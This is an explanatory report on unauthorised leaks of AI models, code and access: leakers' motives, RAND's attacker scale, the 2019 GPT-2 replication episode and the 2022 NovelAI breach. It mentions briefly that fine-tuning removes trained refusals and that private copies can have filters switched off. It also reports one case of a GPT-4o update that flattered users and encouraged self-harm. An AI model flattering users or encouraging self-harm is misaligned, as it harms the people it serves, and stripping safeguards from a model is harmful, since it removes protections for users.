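# Leaks of AI models, code and access by people who believe AI should be open or who object to a company's conduct

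## What can be leaked, and the motives of those who leak

A leak of an AI model is a release that the company behind the model did not approve. Someone may put the model on the internet for anyone to download, publish the code around it, or open up access that the company had reserved for a few chosen people. There have been several leaks and near-leaks since 2019, involving companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the people responsible said that AI should be open to everyone or that a company was treating people badly. Others wanted money or wanted to see whether they could do it. Several of the best-known leakers never gave a reason, and their motives remain unknown.

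### Weights, code and access

The consequences of a leak depend mostly on what was leaked. The most serious loss is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They are stored together in one large file, and whoever has the file can run the model and alter it. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* because producing them takes so much expensive computing power, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token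 is about three quarters of a word).

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which makes them open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers deliberate releases, but its account of what users can do afterwards also applies to stolen weights. Developers commonly add filters that catch harmful requests and answers, and anyone running a private copy can switch these off. The refusals trained into the model itself take more work to remove, but fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, can remove them. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Casper and colleagues also credit the open release of DeepSeek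 R1, a Chinese model, with letting independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not do with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A website can stop hosting a file, which makes it harder to find, but copies on other people's machines keep working. A torrent, which shares a file among many users' computers, has no central copy to delete. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which someone had "irreversibly leaked" one of the best models of its day. These were a Meta model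 in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Source code is the text that programmers write. In an AI company it includes the programs that train models and the products through which customers use them. Code is as easy to copy as weights and just as hard to recover. A company can send websites a takedown notice, a demand under copyright law to remove material, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect technical know-how, that stolen weights work at once. Know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads, is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can apply it to every later model as well. Know-how is also easier to take. The weights of a frontier model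 run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them, whereas a researcher can memorise a good training trick.

Customers use a closed model through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's servers. In an access leak, somebody lets unapproved people use the model, for instance by sharing a password or by building a public web page that forwards strangers' requests under an approved tester's credentials. The model never leaves the company, so staff can watch what the intruders request and end the leak by cancelling the credentials. Outsiders keep only what they made or learned before then. Two leakers with identical beliefs can therefore do very different amounts of lasting harm or good, depending on whether they release a model, code or access.

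### Four motives

A leak on principle is an unauthorised release that the leaker justifies by a belief in open AI or by objection to a company's conduct. A company that publishes its own weights is not leaking, however idealistic its reasons. An anonymous uploader who gives no explanation may well be an idealist, but the case cannot be counted as a leak on principle because the motive is unknown.

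People leak because they believe in openness, have a grievance against the company, are curious, or want status or money. A grievance can be a matter of principle, as when an artist objects to how a company treats artists in general, or a personal grudge, as when an engineer wants to get even over a missed promotion. VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording security breaches, lists these separately on its page *Actor Variables*, as "Ideology or protest" and "Grudge or personal offense". Its other motives include "Fun, curiosity, or pride" and financial gain. STIX, a format in which security teams exchange reports about attackers, has a finer list under the heading *attack motivation*, which separates the wish to become well known from personal satisfaction such as curiosity or thrill-seeking.

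VERIS also lets users record several motives for one incident or mark the motive as "Unknown". Both options suit AI leaks. A person can sincerely believe that models should be free and also enjoy the praise. In a group, one member may have joined for the cause and another for companionship. Intel (2015), a paper on attackers' motives, treats the causes of groups separately from the personal motives of individuals.

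### Where the belief in openness comes from

The belief is much older than the AI industry. Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984) traces it to students and programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who gathered around an early computer, the TX-0, in the late 1950s. Levy wrote down the rules they lived by and named them the Hacker Ethic, which held that all information should be free and that one should mistrust authority. The first rule had a practical basis. The TX-0 came with almost no software, and if everyone could take the best version of a program from a shared drawer and improve it, nobody wasted time writing it again. Gabriella Coleman's scholarly account of hacker culture, *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls* (2012), also puts commitment to the freedom of information and mistrust of authority at the head of the ethic.

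Levy's hackers also took things. Many of them came from a model railway club whose members, when they needed diodes or relays, would go out after dark and take them from wherever the university kept them. They were otherwise honest and did not think of this as stealing, which Levy called "willful blindness".

Not everyone in the wider movement thought that information was simply free, either. The writer Stewart Brand famously said that information wants to be free, but *Hackers, 25 years later*, a short item on Levy's book, gives a version in which information also "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable". Model weights are an extreme case of both, since they cost a fortune to produce and almost nothing to copy.

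Richard Stallman, who had worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, argued in *The GNU Manifesto* (1985) that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with others who liked it. He reasoned that restricting a program's use reduces what everyone gets from it, and that everyone would be poorer if everyone behaved that way. He refused to sign non-disclosure agreements, resigned from the lab so that MIT would have no legal claim on his work, and set about writing a complete free operating system himself, rather than calling on people to copy and share proprietary software. He wrote that by using his system, programmers could be generous to everyone "and obey the law". According to the GNU project, the people who introduced the name "open source" in 1998 disagreed with the ethical side of his movement. So a person who says that AI should be open may mean that secrecy wrongs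 the public, or only that open development produces better software, which is a much weaker reason to break a contract.

The *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), which bears the signature of the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, goes beyond sharing one's own work and explicitly calls for releasing other people's. Its target was academic publishing, where companies charge for access to research papers. Swartz, if he was the author, told those who already had access, "students, librarians, scientists", that they had a duty to share it with the world. He noted with approval that they were already trading passwords and fetching papers for friends. He also called for taking information "wherever it is stored", copying it and putting it online, and he placed all this in the tradition of civil disobedience. WBUR's *Aaron Swartz And The Open Access Movement* (2013), a radio programme broadcast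 the week after Swartz killed himself, quoted the manifesto as a summary of what he had stood for.

Much of this applies to AI with few changes. The privileged student with a library password resembles an early-access partner, meaning a customer, researcher, artist or contractor who is given a model before general release. But Swartz was writing about the world's scientific and cultural heritage, most of which the publishers had not created, whereas AI companies do make their models' weights. Applying the manifesto to weights therefore requires a further claim, for instance that a model trained on the public's writing belongs in part to the public. The comparison with civil disobedience is also weaker, because the manifesto calls on people to "come into the light" and those who upload weights have mostly preferred to stay anonymous.

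### What would count as evidence of a motive

The best evidence of a leaker's motive is a signed statement by the leaker about that particular leak, written around the time it happened. Even then, the leaker has an interest in claiming to have acted on principle, which sounds better than spite or vanity, especially to a judge. Such a statement is stronger evidence when the leaker lost something by making it, such as a job, and when the leaker's conduct fits it.

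A manifesto is weaker evidence of motive, because it records what somebody believes in general and not why they did a given thing. Its authorship can also be uncertain. The 2008 manifesto ends with Swartz's name, a month and a place, but according to a note on Mark Carrigan's website, which reposted it in 2016, the editor of Swartz's collected writings regards its authorship as contentious. If there is doubt about who wrote a signed and famous document, there is much more reason to doubt who wrote an unsigned note attached to a stolen file.

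A company can often establish who leaked, because it has the server logs and may be able to tell whose account or copy was the source. It knows little more than anyone else about why they did it, and it has its own reasons to prefer one story. It will tend to describe the leaker as a thief if it wants a prosecution, and may prefer to describe them as an over-enthusiastic friend if it wants to keep its partners.

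That leaves inferring motives from behaviour, which works much better for some motives than for others. People who leak for money often leave evidence such as a ransom demand, an offer to sell the file, a payment or a new job at a rival. A grievance is believable if the complaint was on record before the leak. People who leak out of curiosity or for status tend to boast, or to share the find with a small circle and do little else with it. Belief in openness is the hardest motive to infer, because believers typically release a free copy to everyone, and so would someone who wanted to embarrass the company or impress a forum. A free release is evidence that the leaker wasn't simply trying to sell the file, but it is not conclusive, since a thief who failed to find a buyer might publish it out of spite. People who enjoy a free download also have some reason to credit the uploader with ideals.

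### Where leakers sit in RAND's scale

Security planners usually sort attackers by what they can do. The best-known scale in AI comes from RAND's 2024 report, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced it in 2026. It has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), and each includes the abilities of the levels below it.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | RAND's examples |
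|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | days | $1,000 | no infrastructure, no access | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1 | weeks | $10,000 | own hacking tools, no access | professional hackers working opportunistically |
| OC3 | 10 | months | $1 million | major hacking infrastructure; or an insider with few resources but real access | crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
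| OC4 | 100 | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, state support | many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure built over decades | the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's scale ranks attackers by their resources, not their motives. A hobbyist with a free weekend is at OC1 whether they act out of idealism or hope to sell what they find. An idealistic employee is at OC3, with crime syndicates and terrorists. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This is sensible for planning a security budget, but it makes the scale a poor guide to how dangerous someone who leaks on principle is. When RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of attack was, they scored each level by its most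 capable actor. For the more technical methods at OC3, that will usually be the syndicate, so a disgruntled researcher who could never write such an attack gets the same score.

Concern about insiders was a point of growing agreement among the 32 experts RAND interviewed. RAND warned that its second level of security, designed to stop OC2, does not cover insiders at all. The third level adds tighter limits on access to the weights, software that lets staff use a model without copying it, and sign-off by more than one person for sensitive operations. None of these measures depends on knowing why somebody might leak. Motive matters more for other kinds of prevention, such as hearing out a complaint before it leads to a release. Motive also affects whether an outsider has to recruit the employee. Bribery and extortion, two of the methods on RAND's list, require an outsider, but an employee can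 leak out of conviction without being recruited. A spy can still exploit that conviction by posing as a fellow believer.

Early-access partners fit the scale worst. OC1 and OC2 cover attackers with no prior access to the organisation, and the insider part of OC3 covers people within it. A partner is outside the company but has its permission to use the model. If the company has given the partner a copy of the weights, leaking them takes no budget and almost no skill.

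## GPT-2 in 2019: a planned release that its author called off

In the earliest case, which involved no theft, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had rebuilt a language model that OpenAI was holding back and that he intended to put his copy online. A week later he changed his mind. He explained both decisions under his own name, so his motives are far better documented than those of most people who have leaked a model.

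### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text and, by doing this repeatedly, could write whole passages. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and faked or abusive posts on social media. It published only a much smaller version, of 124 million parameters (OpenAI at first counted 117 million), and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

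The fears about GPT-2 reflected the state of AI in 2019. OpenAI thought the model's best samples came close to human quality over a page or more, but it needed a few tries to get a good one. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of this class from scratch for about $20.

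In 2019, though, researchers were used to putting their finished models online. Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision, and critics suspected a bid for media attention. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It also acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that fewer of them would do so and that the field would use the time to discuss what ought to be published.

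In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between. That month it published a 355-million-parameter model and shared the two larger ones privately with research partners.

The plan worked only if other people waited too. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on interviews with many of those involved, breaks a trained model down into code, data and computing power. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and the data came from the public web, so the main obstacle to reproducing the model was computing power, which would have cost a buyer roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Many companies and universities could afford that, and a student could train the model if somebody else paid.

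### How Leahy built his copy

Leahy used Google's cloud computers for free through a programme for researchers, and did most of the work in April and May in a university computer lab. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), his technical account, he estimated that he had worked about 200 hours and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never used this type of model before.

OpenAI had published code for the model's structure, which Leahy later told Shevlane was about 80% of what he needed. He wrote the rest and collected his own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. The first machines Google lent him did not have enough memory for the model, and he had more or less given up when Google's staff wrote to ask for feedback on the hardware. He told them what he had been trying to do, and they offered him a much larger machine. He estimated that the computing time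 was worth about $43,000.

Leahy thought someone at Google found the whole thing funny. Shevlane prefers a commercial explanation, which he heard from another student helped by the same programme. Google makes its own AI chips, and on this account every copy of GPT-2 trained on them advertised them over Nvidia's.

Leahy took from OpenAI only what it had already given away. He did not hack into a computer or break a contract, and he owned the file he proposed to publish. Because he needed nobody's permission, publishing it could not have been a leak on principle as defined here. He would have defied only an expectation that other researchers would hold back while OpenAI did. For the public, however, publishing a good copy would have had much the same result as a leak, since anyone could have downloaded a model that OpenAI thought unsafe to release.

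He very likely meant it, since he had already published his smaller models, one of which was slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released at that point.

### His case for publishing

Leahy explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", posted on the same day as the technical account. He wrote that he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

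He had admired OpenAI, but at first he assumed that it was restricting information out of greed. He described it to Shevlane as "a big entity that's hoarding information". He also disagreed with its policy staff about how dangerous GPT-2 was.

Leahy then argued that the technology might do some good by forcing people to deal properly with misinformation online. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion of the episode on the web forum LessWrong, includes a passage in which he considers an alternative, software that detects what people should not trust. He objected that people would still need to trust something, because they would be trusting the machine's judgement instead of their own.

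Finally, Leahy asked his critics to read the arguments and then convince him, by email or on Twitter, and promised to change course if they did. This made publication the default and put the burden of persuasion on anyone who wanted secrecy. Most AI researchers at the time took the same view.

The argument about misinformation is the most interesting of these and the most fragile. It requires a model that is good enough at producing false text to alarm people into better habits, but not so good that it does more harm than the lesson is worth. Leahy was confident of the second point from his own assessment of GPT-2, which OpenAI had studied for longer.

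In interviews with Shevlane, he also gave some less lofty motives. He said that he distrusted authority and called himself a curious hacker, meaning someone with technical ability who is drawn to whatever is off limits. He thought OpenAI had turned the model into a myth by withholding it, which would put off established researchers but make copying it more attractive to someone like him. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he said. The free computers mattered too. These remarks are believable partly because they don't flatter him. His principle, his suspicion of the company, his taste for forbidden things and his wish for attention all gave him reasons to publish.

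### The people who answered him

The post spread well beyond AI researchers. Leahy heard from cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and one objection came from a Spanish website about motherhood. He thought most people who replied wanted him to publish. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, a similar model designed to write and detect fake news, shared the post as evidence against OpenAI, arguing that staged release was not keeping much back if an undergraduate could do this.

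Leahy had emailed OpenAI at the same time as he posted, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the scientists who had built GPT-2. Clark discussed misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing the Russian disinformation campaign on social media around the annexation of Crimea, and did not scold Leahy. Leahy came away thinking better of the people at OpenAI and somewhat more worried about the model, but he still planned to publish it.

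He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on how to build superintelligent AI safely and that Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris began by conceding the point on which Clark had pressed Leahy. He didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, because a tool for producing babble mattered little compared with the far more powerful systems to come. He was concerned about how AI laboratories would behave when those systems arrived. If they were competing to publish or sell first, they might not take the time to make the systems safe. OpenAI had just tried delaying a release out of caution, and he wanted that to become normal before it was needed.

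Leahy changed his mind at once. He thought there was a small chance that people would remember GPT-2 as the case that set the rules, and he did not want to be known as the first person to break them. He told Shevlane that he wanted a field in which researchers who were unsure about a model's dangers could take their time without being ridiculed. He saw the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you" and thought he had been part of the problem.

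Shlegeris probably succeeded where Clark had not because Clark's case required Leahy to give up his own view of GPT-2, while Shlegeris asked him only to think about the example he was setting. The earlier call may still have helped, since it is easier to respect a company's caution after deciding that the company is not simply greedy. One problem with Shlegeris's argument is that it asks outsiders to respect a delay even when they think the danger is imaginary, and a company that wanted secrecy for commercial reasons could make the same request.

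### A copy that did not work

On 13 June, Leahy announced his reversal in a post and conceded in a short *Addendum* that his copy, which OpenAI had helped him test, was much worse than the original. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text, so lower scores are better. Very roughly, a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The last column gives the best results before GPT-2, as OpenAI reported them in February.

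| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's copy | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The copy did worse on all three tests than the models GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. His first evaluation had been careless, because he had let training text get into the test text, and the samples he had posted came from a half-trained version of the model. He blamed himself for getting cold feet and rushing.

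The copy had the same number of parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on at least as much hardware, but Leahy had used a different training algorithm to save memory and had gathered and prepared the text differently. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right, that the main problem was too little data, and that another month and more money would have made the model far better. Leahy also believed that the faults were easy to fix, and that someone might use his file as a shortcut to a stronger model. He was tempted to keep working on it but decided to stop.

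One LessWrong reader argued that withholding a model that didn't work was purely symbolic, and that an essay on responsible restraint was a flattering way out of an embarrassment. Another thought that Leahy had changed his mind because important people were nice to him, and that he would have published out of spite if they had made the same arguments rudely. The person who started the discussion replied that Leahy had spent an hour with friendly people from a famous company and still planned to publish afterward, which is hard to explain by flattery.

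The sceptics have a point about the reversal, because Leahy knew the copy was weak when he announced that he would withhold it. Nobody can tell whether he would have withheld a good one. He did give up the chance to repair it, a smaller but real sacrifice. The original announcement is better evidence because he made it when he believed he had matched OpenAI.

Another complaint was that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris, whose conversation with Leahy stopped the release, confirmed that they would not have talked if Leahy had not gone public. The conversation also depended on Leahy leaving more than three weeks for objections.

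### What became of the full model

In August OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Several companies were deliberately holding back. Hugging Face, which was publicly committed to open-source AI, waited partly because it thought it unfair to publish first after borrowing so much from OpenAI's work. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fears were overblown but waited out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully.

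Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a replica with 1.5 billion parameters. On most tests it scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and that two students with no experience of language models had shown that it wasn't. They had used Google's free computers, and Google's staff had asked them to release the model quietly to avoid another round of publicity like Leahy's. The students emailed some of the GPT-2 scientists for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a public copy by less than two months, counting from his own deadline. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, and Zellers's team released the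 largest version of Grover.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2, weights included, on 5 November 2019. Readers in a Cornell University survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed a small step. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although one of its partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. The company presented the release as the completion of its original plan, but an employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) similarly wrote in the company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results.

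Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody making progress on it. They acknowledged they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. In 2024 Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to being right about a market but wrong about when it will move.

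Leahy went on to work with EleutherAI, a group that, VentureBeat reported, set out to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model, and make the result open source. Shlegeris had changed Leahy's view of how an outsider should treat a developer's request for time, but had not turned him against open models.

Staged release was vulnerable to leaks as well as replication, because it gave partners access to unreleased models. Some of OpenAI's partners had signed legal agreements to receive GPT-2, and its largest version stayed off the public internet until OpenAI published it. In 2022, Stability AI offered the image generator Stable Diffusion through its own service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

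## NovelAI in 2022: a stolen image model and an unknown thief

In October 2022 somebody broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and drawing pictures with AI. The company's new image model was soon circulating on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Whoever took it has left no known explanation.

### Three days after the launch

NovelAI belongs to Anlatan, a company formed in June 2021 with headquarters in Delaware. Anlatan first sold software that helps people write stories. On 3 October 2022 it added NovelAI Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions and specialises in anime. The model was closed, and only subscribers could use it. It was immediately popular in Japan, and by 13 October users of Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, had posted 2,111 works tagged with its name.

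Objections came just as quickly. NovelAI had said on Twitter that it trained the model on Danbooru, a website where volunteers collect anime illustrations and label them with detailed tags. Users had copied many of the pictures from Pixiv or Twitter. Danbooru's operators said they had no connection to NovelAI and did not condone what it was doing. Some critics objected most to the company charging for the results. Kosuke Terauchi, a Japanese lawyer, noted that Japan had allowed this kind of training since a 2018 change in the law, while in the United States its legality would depend on the doctrine of fair use.

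The break-in happened on 6 October. NovelAI told its users that someone had got into its repositories on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and that the leak included proprietary software and source code. The files appeared on 4chan as a torrent and included the weights of the company's anime image models. According to a later takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan (2022), they also included some of the code that ran the service. The notice objects to the distribution of "our model and development code" and to a copied piece of the company's server software, called hydra.

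The company has not publicly explained how the intruder got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a skilled attack, a stolen password or an insider. They also do not know whether the intruder was the person who uploaded the files.

### What made the model worth having

NovelAI built its image model on Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published that August. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. A second network, CLIP, turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer each step. In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a transcript of a session with users that October, Stability AI's founder said the training took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips at about $4 an hour, which comes to about $600,000. NovelAI got the weights for free and fine-tuned the model on anime pictures and their tags, so that a user could type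 a list such as "purple eyes, short hair, green scarf" and get a picture that roughly matched it.

Five days after the theft, NovelAI published a technical post on its changes to Stable Diffusion. One concerned CLIP, which processes a prompt in layers. Stable Diffusion uses the output of the last layer, where the values change abruptly in preparation for condensing the prompt into one short summary. NovelAI used the layer before it and found that the model learned more quickly to keep the tags in a list separate. One test used the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair, and for part of the training the red of the dress spread into her hair and eyes, especially when the model used the last layer.

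Another change dealt with cropping. Training on graphics chips is most efficient when all the pictures in a batch are the same size, so developers usually cut a square from the middle of each picture and discard the rest. This removes a third of the height of a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel portrait, often including the head and feet. The model then learns to draw people without heads or feet. It also learns wrong meanings for words, since a picture tagged "crown" may no longer contain one.

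To solve this, NovelAI sorted the pictures into "buckets" by shape. It started with a width of 256 pixels and went up in steps of 64, pairing each width with the greatest height that kept the area within 512 × 768 pixels and both sides within 1,024. It then did the same with width and height swapped, and added a square bucket. Each picture went into the bucket closest to its proportions, and each training batch came from a single bucket. The portrait in the example would fit the 512 × 768 bucket exactly and need no cropping. The program chose buckets at random, in proportion to the number of pictures they still held, so that the small ones would not run out early and leave only the most common shapes for the end of training. The pictures usually fitted their buckets so closely that cropping removed fewer than 32 pixels.

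NovelAI also tripled the maximum prompt length to 225 tokens. A detailed list of tags soon exceeds the 75 tokens that CLIP accepts, so NovelAI split longer prompts into pieces of 75, passed each through CLIP separately and joined the results.

The last change, which the company called hypernetworks, later caused a quarrel. Hypernetworks are small add-on networks that adjust the signals where the large model relates the prompt to the picture, without changing the model itself. They are a good way to teach it a new character or style from a few examples, since fine-tuning the whole model on so little material tends to damage its general ability. An employee called Kurumuz began work on them in 2021 for the company's text models. NovelAI adapted them to Stable Diffusion after Stability AI gave it the model for research before the public launch.

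Anyone with enough pictures and computing power could have applied these methods after reading the post. Mostaque believed that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements within about a week anyway. If he was right, the theft gave the public the know-how only a few days early. That reasoning does not cover the finished weights or the company's server code, which the post did not contain. RAND's tally of irreversibly leaked leading models omits NovelAI's, presumably because it was adapted from a model that anyone could already download.

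### Why the intruder did it

Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, and no known manifesto, interview or court case establishes the motive. Anyone who calls the leak ideological is therefore inferring the intruder's beliefs from the fact that the files were free.

A believer in open AI would have had reason to object to NovelAI, which had taken a model that Stability AI gave away and pictures that it had not paid for, and had put the result behind a subscription. Some users later made this argument. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread whose title alleges copyright infringement by a free anime model, one user asked whether NovelAI's use of other people's art was not piracy too. But that user was a stranger defending free models well after the event. The comment helps explain why people felt entitled to use such models, though it is little evidence of why somebody broke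 into a company's repositories.

The leak seems unlikely to have been a protest on artists' behalf, although it came during a public row about their rights. Publishing the model let many more people imitate the same artists, without paying and with no company for the artists to complain to. An intruder who was angry about the training data could have helped them more by publishing a list of it.

The intruder may also have wanted money. No ransom demand or offer to sell the files was publicly reported, but companies do not always disclose such things. Or the intruder may simply have wanted the model, or wanted to see whether the break-in would work, and then shared the files as people share pirated films. The server code slightly supports this explanation. It was of no use to someone who only wanted to make pictures, so the intruder may have copied whatever was within reach. Curiosity or ordinary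 piracy seems at least as likely as idealism, though the evidence for any of these motives is thin.

### The quarrel over AUTOMATIC1111

The best-known person in the affair, AUTOMATIC1111, was not accused of the break-in. AUTOMATIC1111 is the pseudonym of the main developer of a free program, usually called the web UI, that lets people with no programming skill run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), part of a Chinese community guide unaffiliated with NovelAI, gives a chronological account of the affair based on anonymous notes and forum posts.

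After the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, which let his program use the leaked files. Mostaque condemned this and accused him of stealing code. AUTOMATIC1111 denied it, saying that he had written his code from research finished long before, that the function had been public since 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had used his code. Moderators of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion community on the chat service Discord then told him to remove the feature, saying that NovelAI's core developers thought it must be connected with the leaked source code. He refused, saying that the code was his own and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model, and the moderators banned him.

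The disagreement was partly about copying. A function that had been public for almost ten months before the break-in is no evidence that AUTOMATIC1111 copied NovelAI's private code, and if that was the only function in dispute, his defence was a good one. It explains less well how his program came to work with NovelAI's files. NovelAI said that its hypernetworks were unrelated to a 2016 technique of the same name, and that its staff had arrived at the design after many attempts. A program that loads them has to put the small networks in the right places. According to novelai.dev, the web UI could already train new hypernetworks by 11 October, the day NovelAI explained the design. AUTOMATIC1111 had probably learned the design from the stolen files, or from somebody who had looked at them, though he could still have written all the code himself.

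Mostaque told users that he had approved the ban himself after reading the messages, some of which were private, so outsiders could not check his judgement. According to imaginAIry's report of the session, he said that Stability AI would not support stolen code or leaked models because of the safety problems and legal liability, and mentioned that the company's own weights had leaked after it released them to academics. He said that NovelAI was an ordinary member of the community and that no money passed between the two companies. He also said that he had not tried to get the web UI removed from GitHub, and that AUTOMATIC1111 was welcome to appeal but had not.

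On the counter-claim, Mostaque agreed that NovelAI had copied some code, but said that it had withdrawn the code and apologised as soon as it was told. He described the code as under the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse a program but requires those who run a modified version as an online service to share their source. That description is doubtful, because dbzer0, a developer who had considered building on the web UI, recalls in *AI Horde’s AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky* that it had no licence at the time. Publishing code without a licence does not give others a general right to reuse it, so if dbzer0 is right, NovelAI had even less excuse for copying the code into a commercial product.

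The difference that mattered to Mostaque was that NovelAI had apologized. Many users thought a company had taken a volunteer's code and kept its place in the community, while the volunteer lost his. Their resentment grew on 13 October, when the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit dropped the web UI from its pinned guide. Later that month, one user listed the AUTOMATIC1111 affair among the reasons to doubt whoever was making Stability AI's decisions. The comment appeared in *Legal issue(s)*, a thread about Stability AI's attempt to have another company's release of Stable Diffusion taken down.

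Mostaque did not oppose open models. In the same session he said that nearly all of Stability AI's researchers and developers had contracts that let them release any model they worked on as open source, and that the company could not legally stop them. By his account, an employee who published a model against management's wishes would not have been leaking it, because the contract allowed the release. AUTOMATIC1111 did not leak anything either. He made someone else's leak easier to use, and he defended that work but did not publicly defend the theft.

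### Copies, notebooks and merges

People who had the files could make the same kind of pictures as NovelAI's subscribers without a subscription, and they kept sharing the files by posting new links when websites removed old ones. On 19 October novelai.dev warned that links to the models were ceasing to work and asked readers to host spare copies if they could. A few days later it passed on a report that a large Chinese internet company seemed to be blocking the files.

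By 9 November the guide also explained how two features of the paid service worked. Variation, which the guide described as nothing very special, sent the finished picture back through the model several times, each time with a different random starting point. Enhance enlarged the picture first and then did much the same.

Anlatan asked one website after another to remove the copies. On 12 November it wrote to Google about two notebooks, documents that run code on Google's computers, which people were using to distribute the leaked weights. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2022), a public list kept by the main site for sharing models, includes a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November. On 30 November Anlatan sent GitHub a notice naming one project, whose instructions linked to the stolen files, and 23 copies that other users had made of it. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had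 caught the same user distributing its model and code. The project had "ImageAI" in its title, but 16 of the copies still had "NovelAI" in theirs, so its author had probably renamed it to attract less attention.

Notices of this kind are much less effective against a merge, which is a new model made by averaging or combining the weights of several others. Merging normally requires the models to have the same architecture. NovelAI's first model had kept the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so hobbyists could combine it with many of the other free models descended from Stable Diffusion. A merge is a new file with a new name, and nothing on it shows which models went into it unless its maker publishes the recipe.

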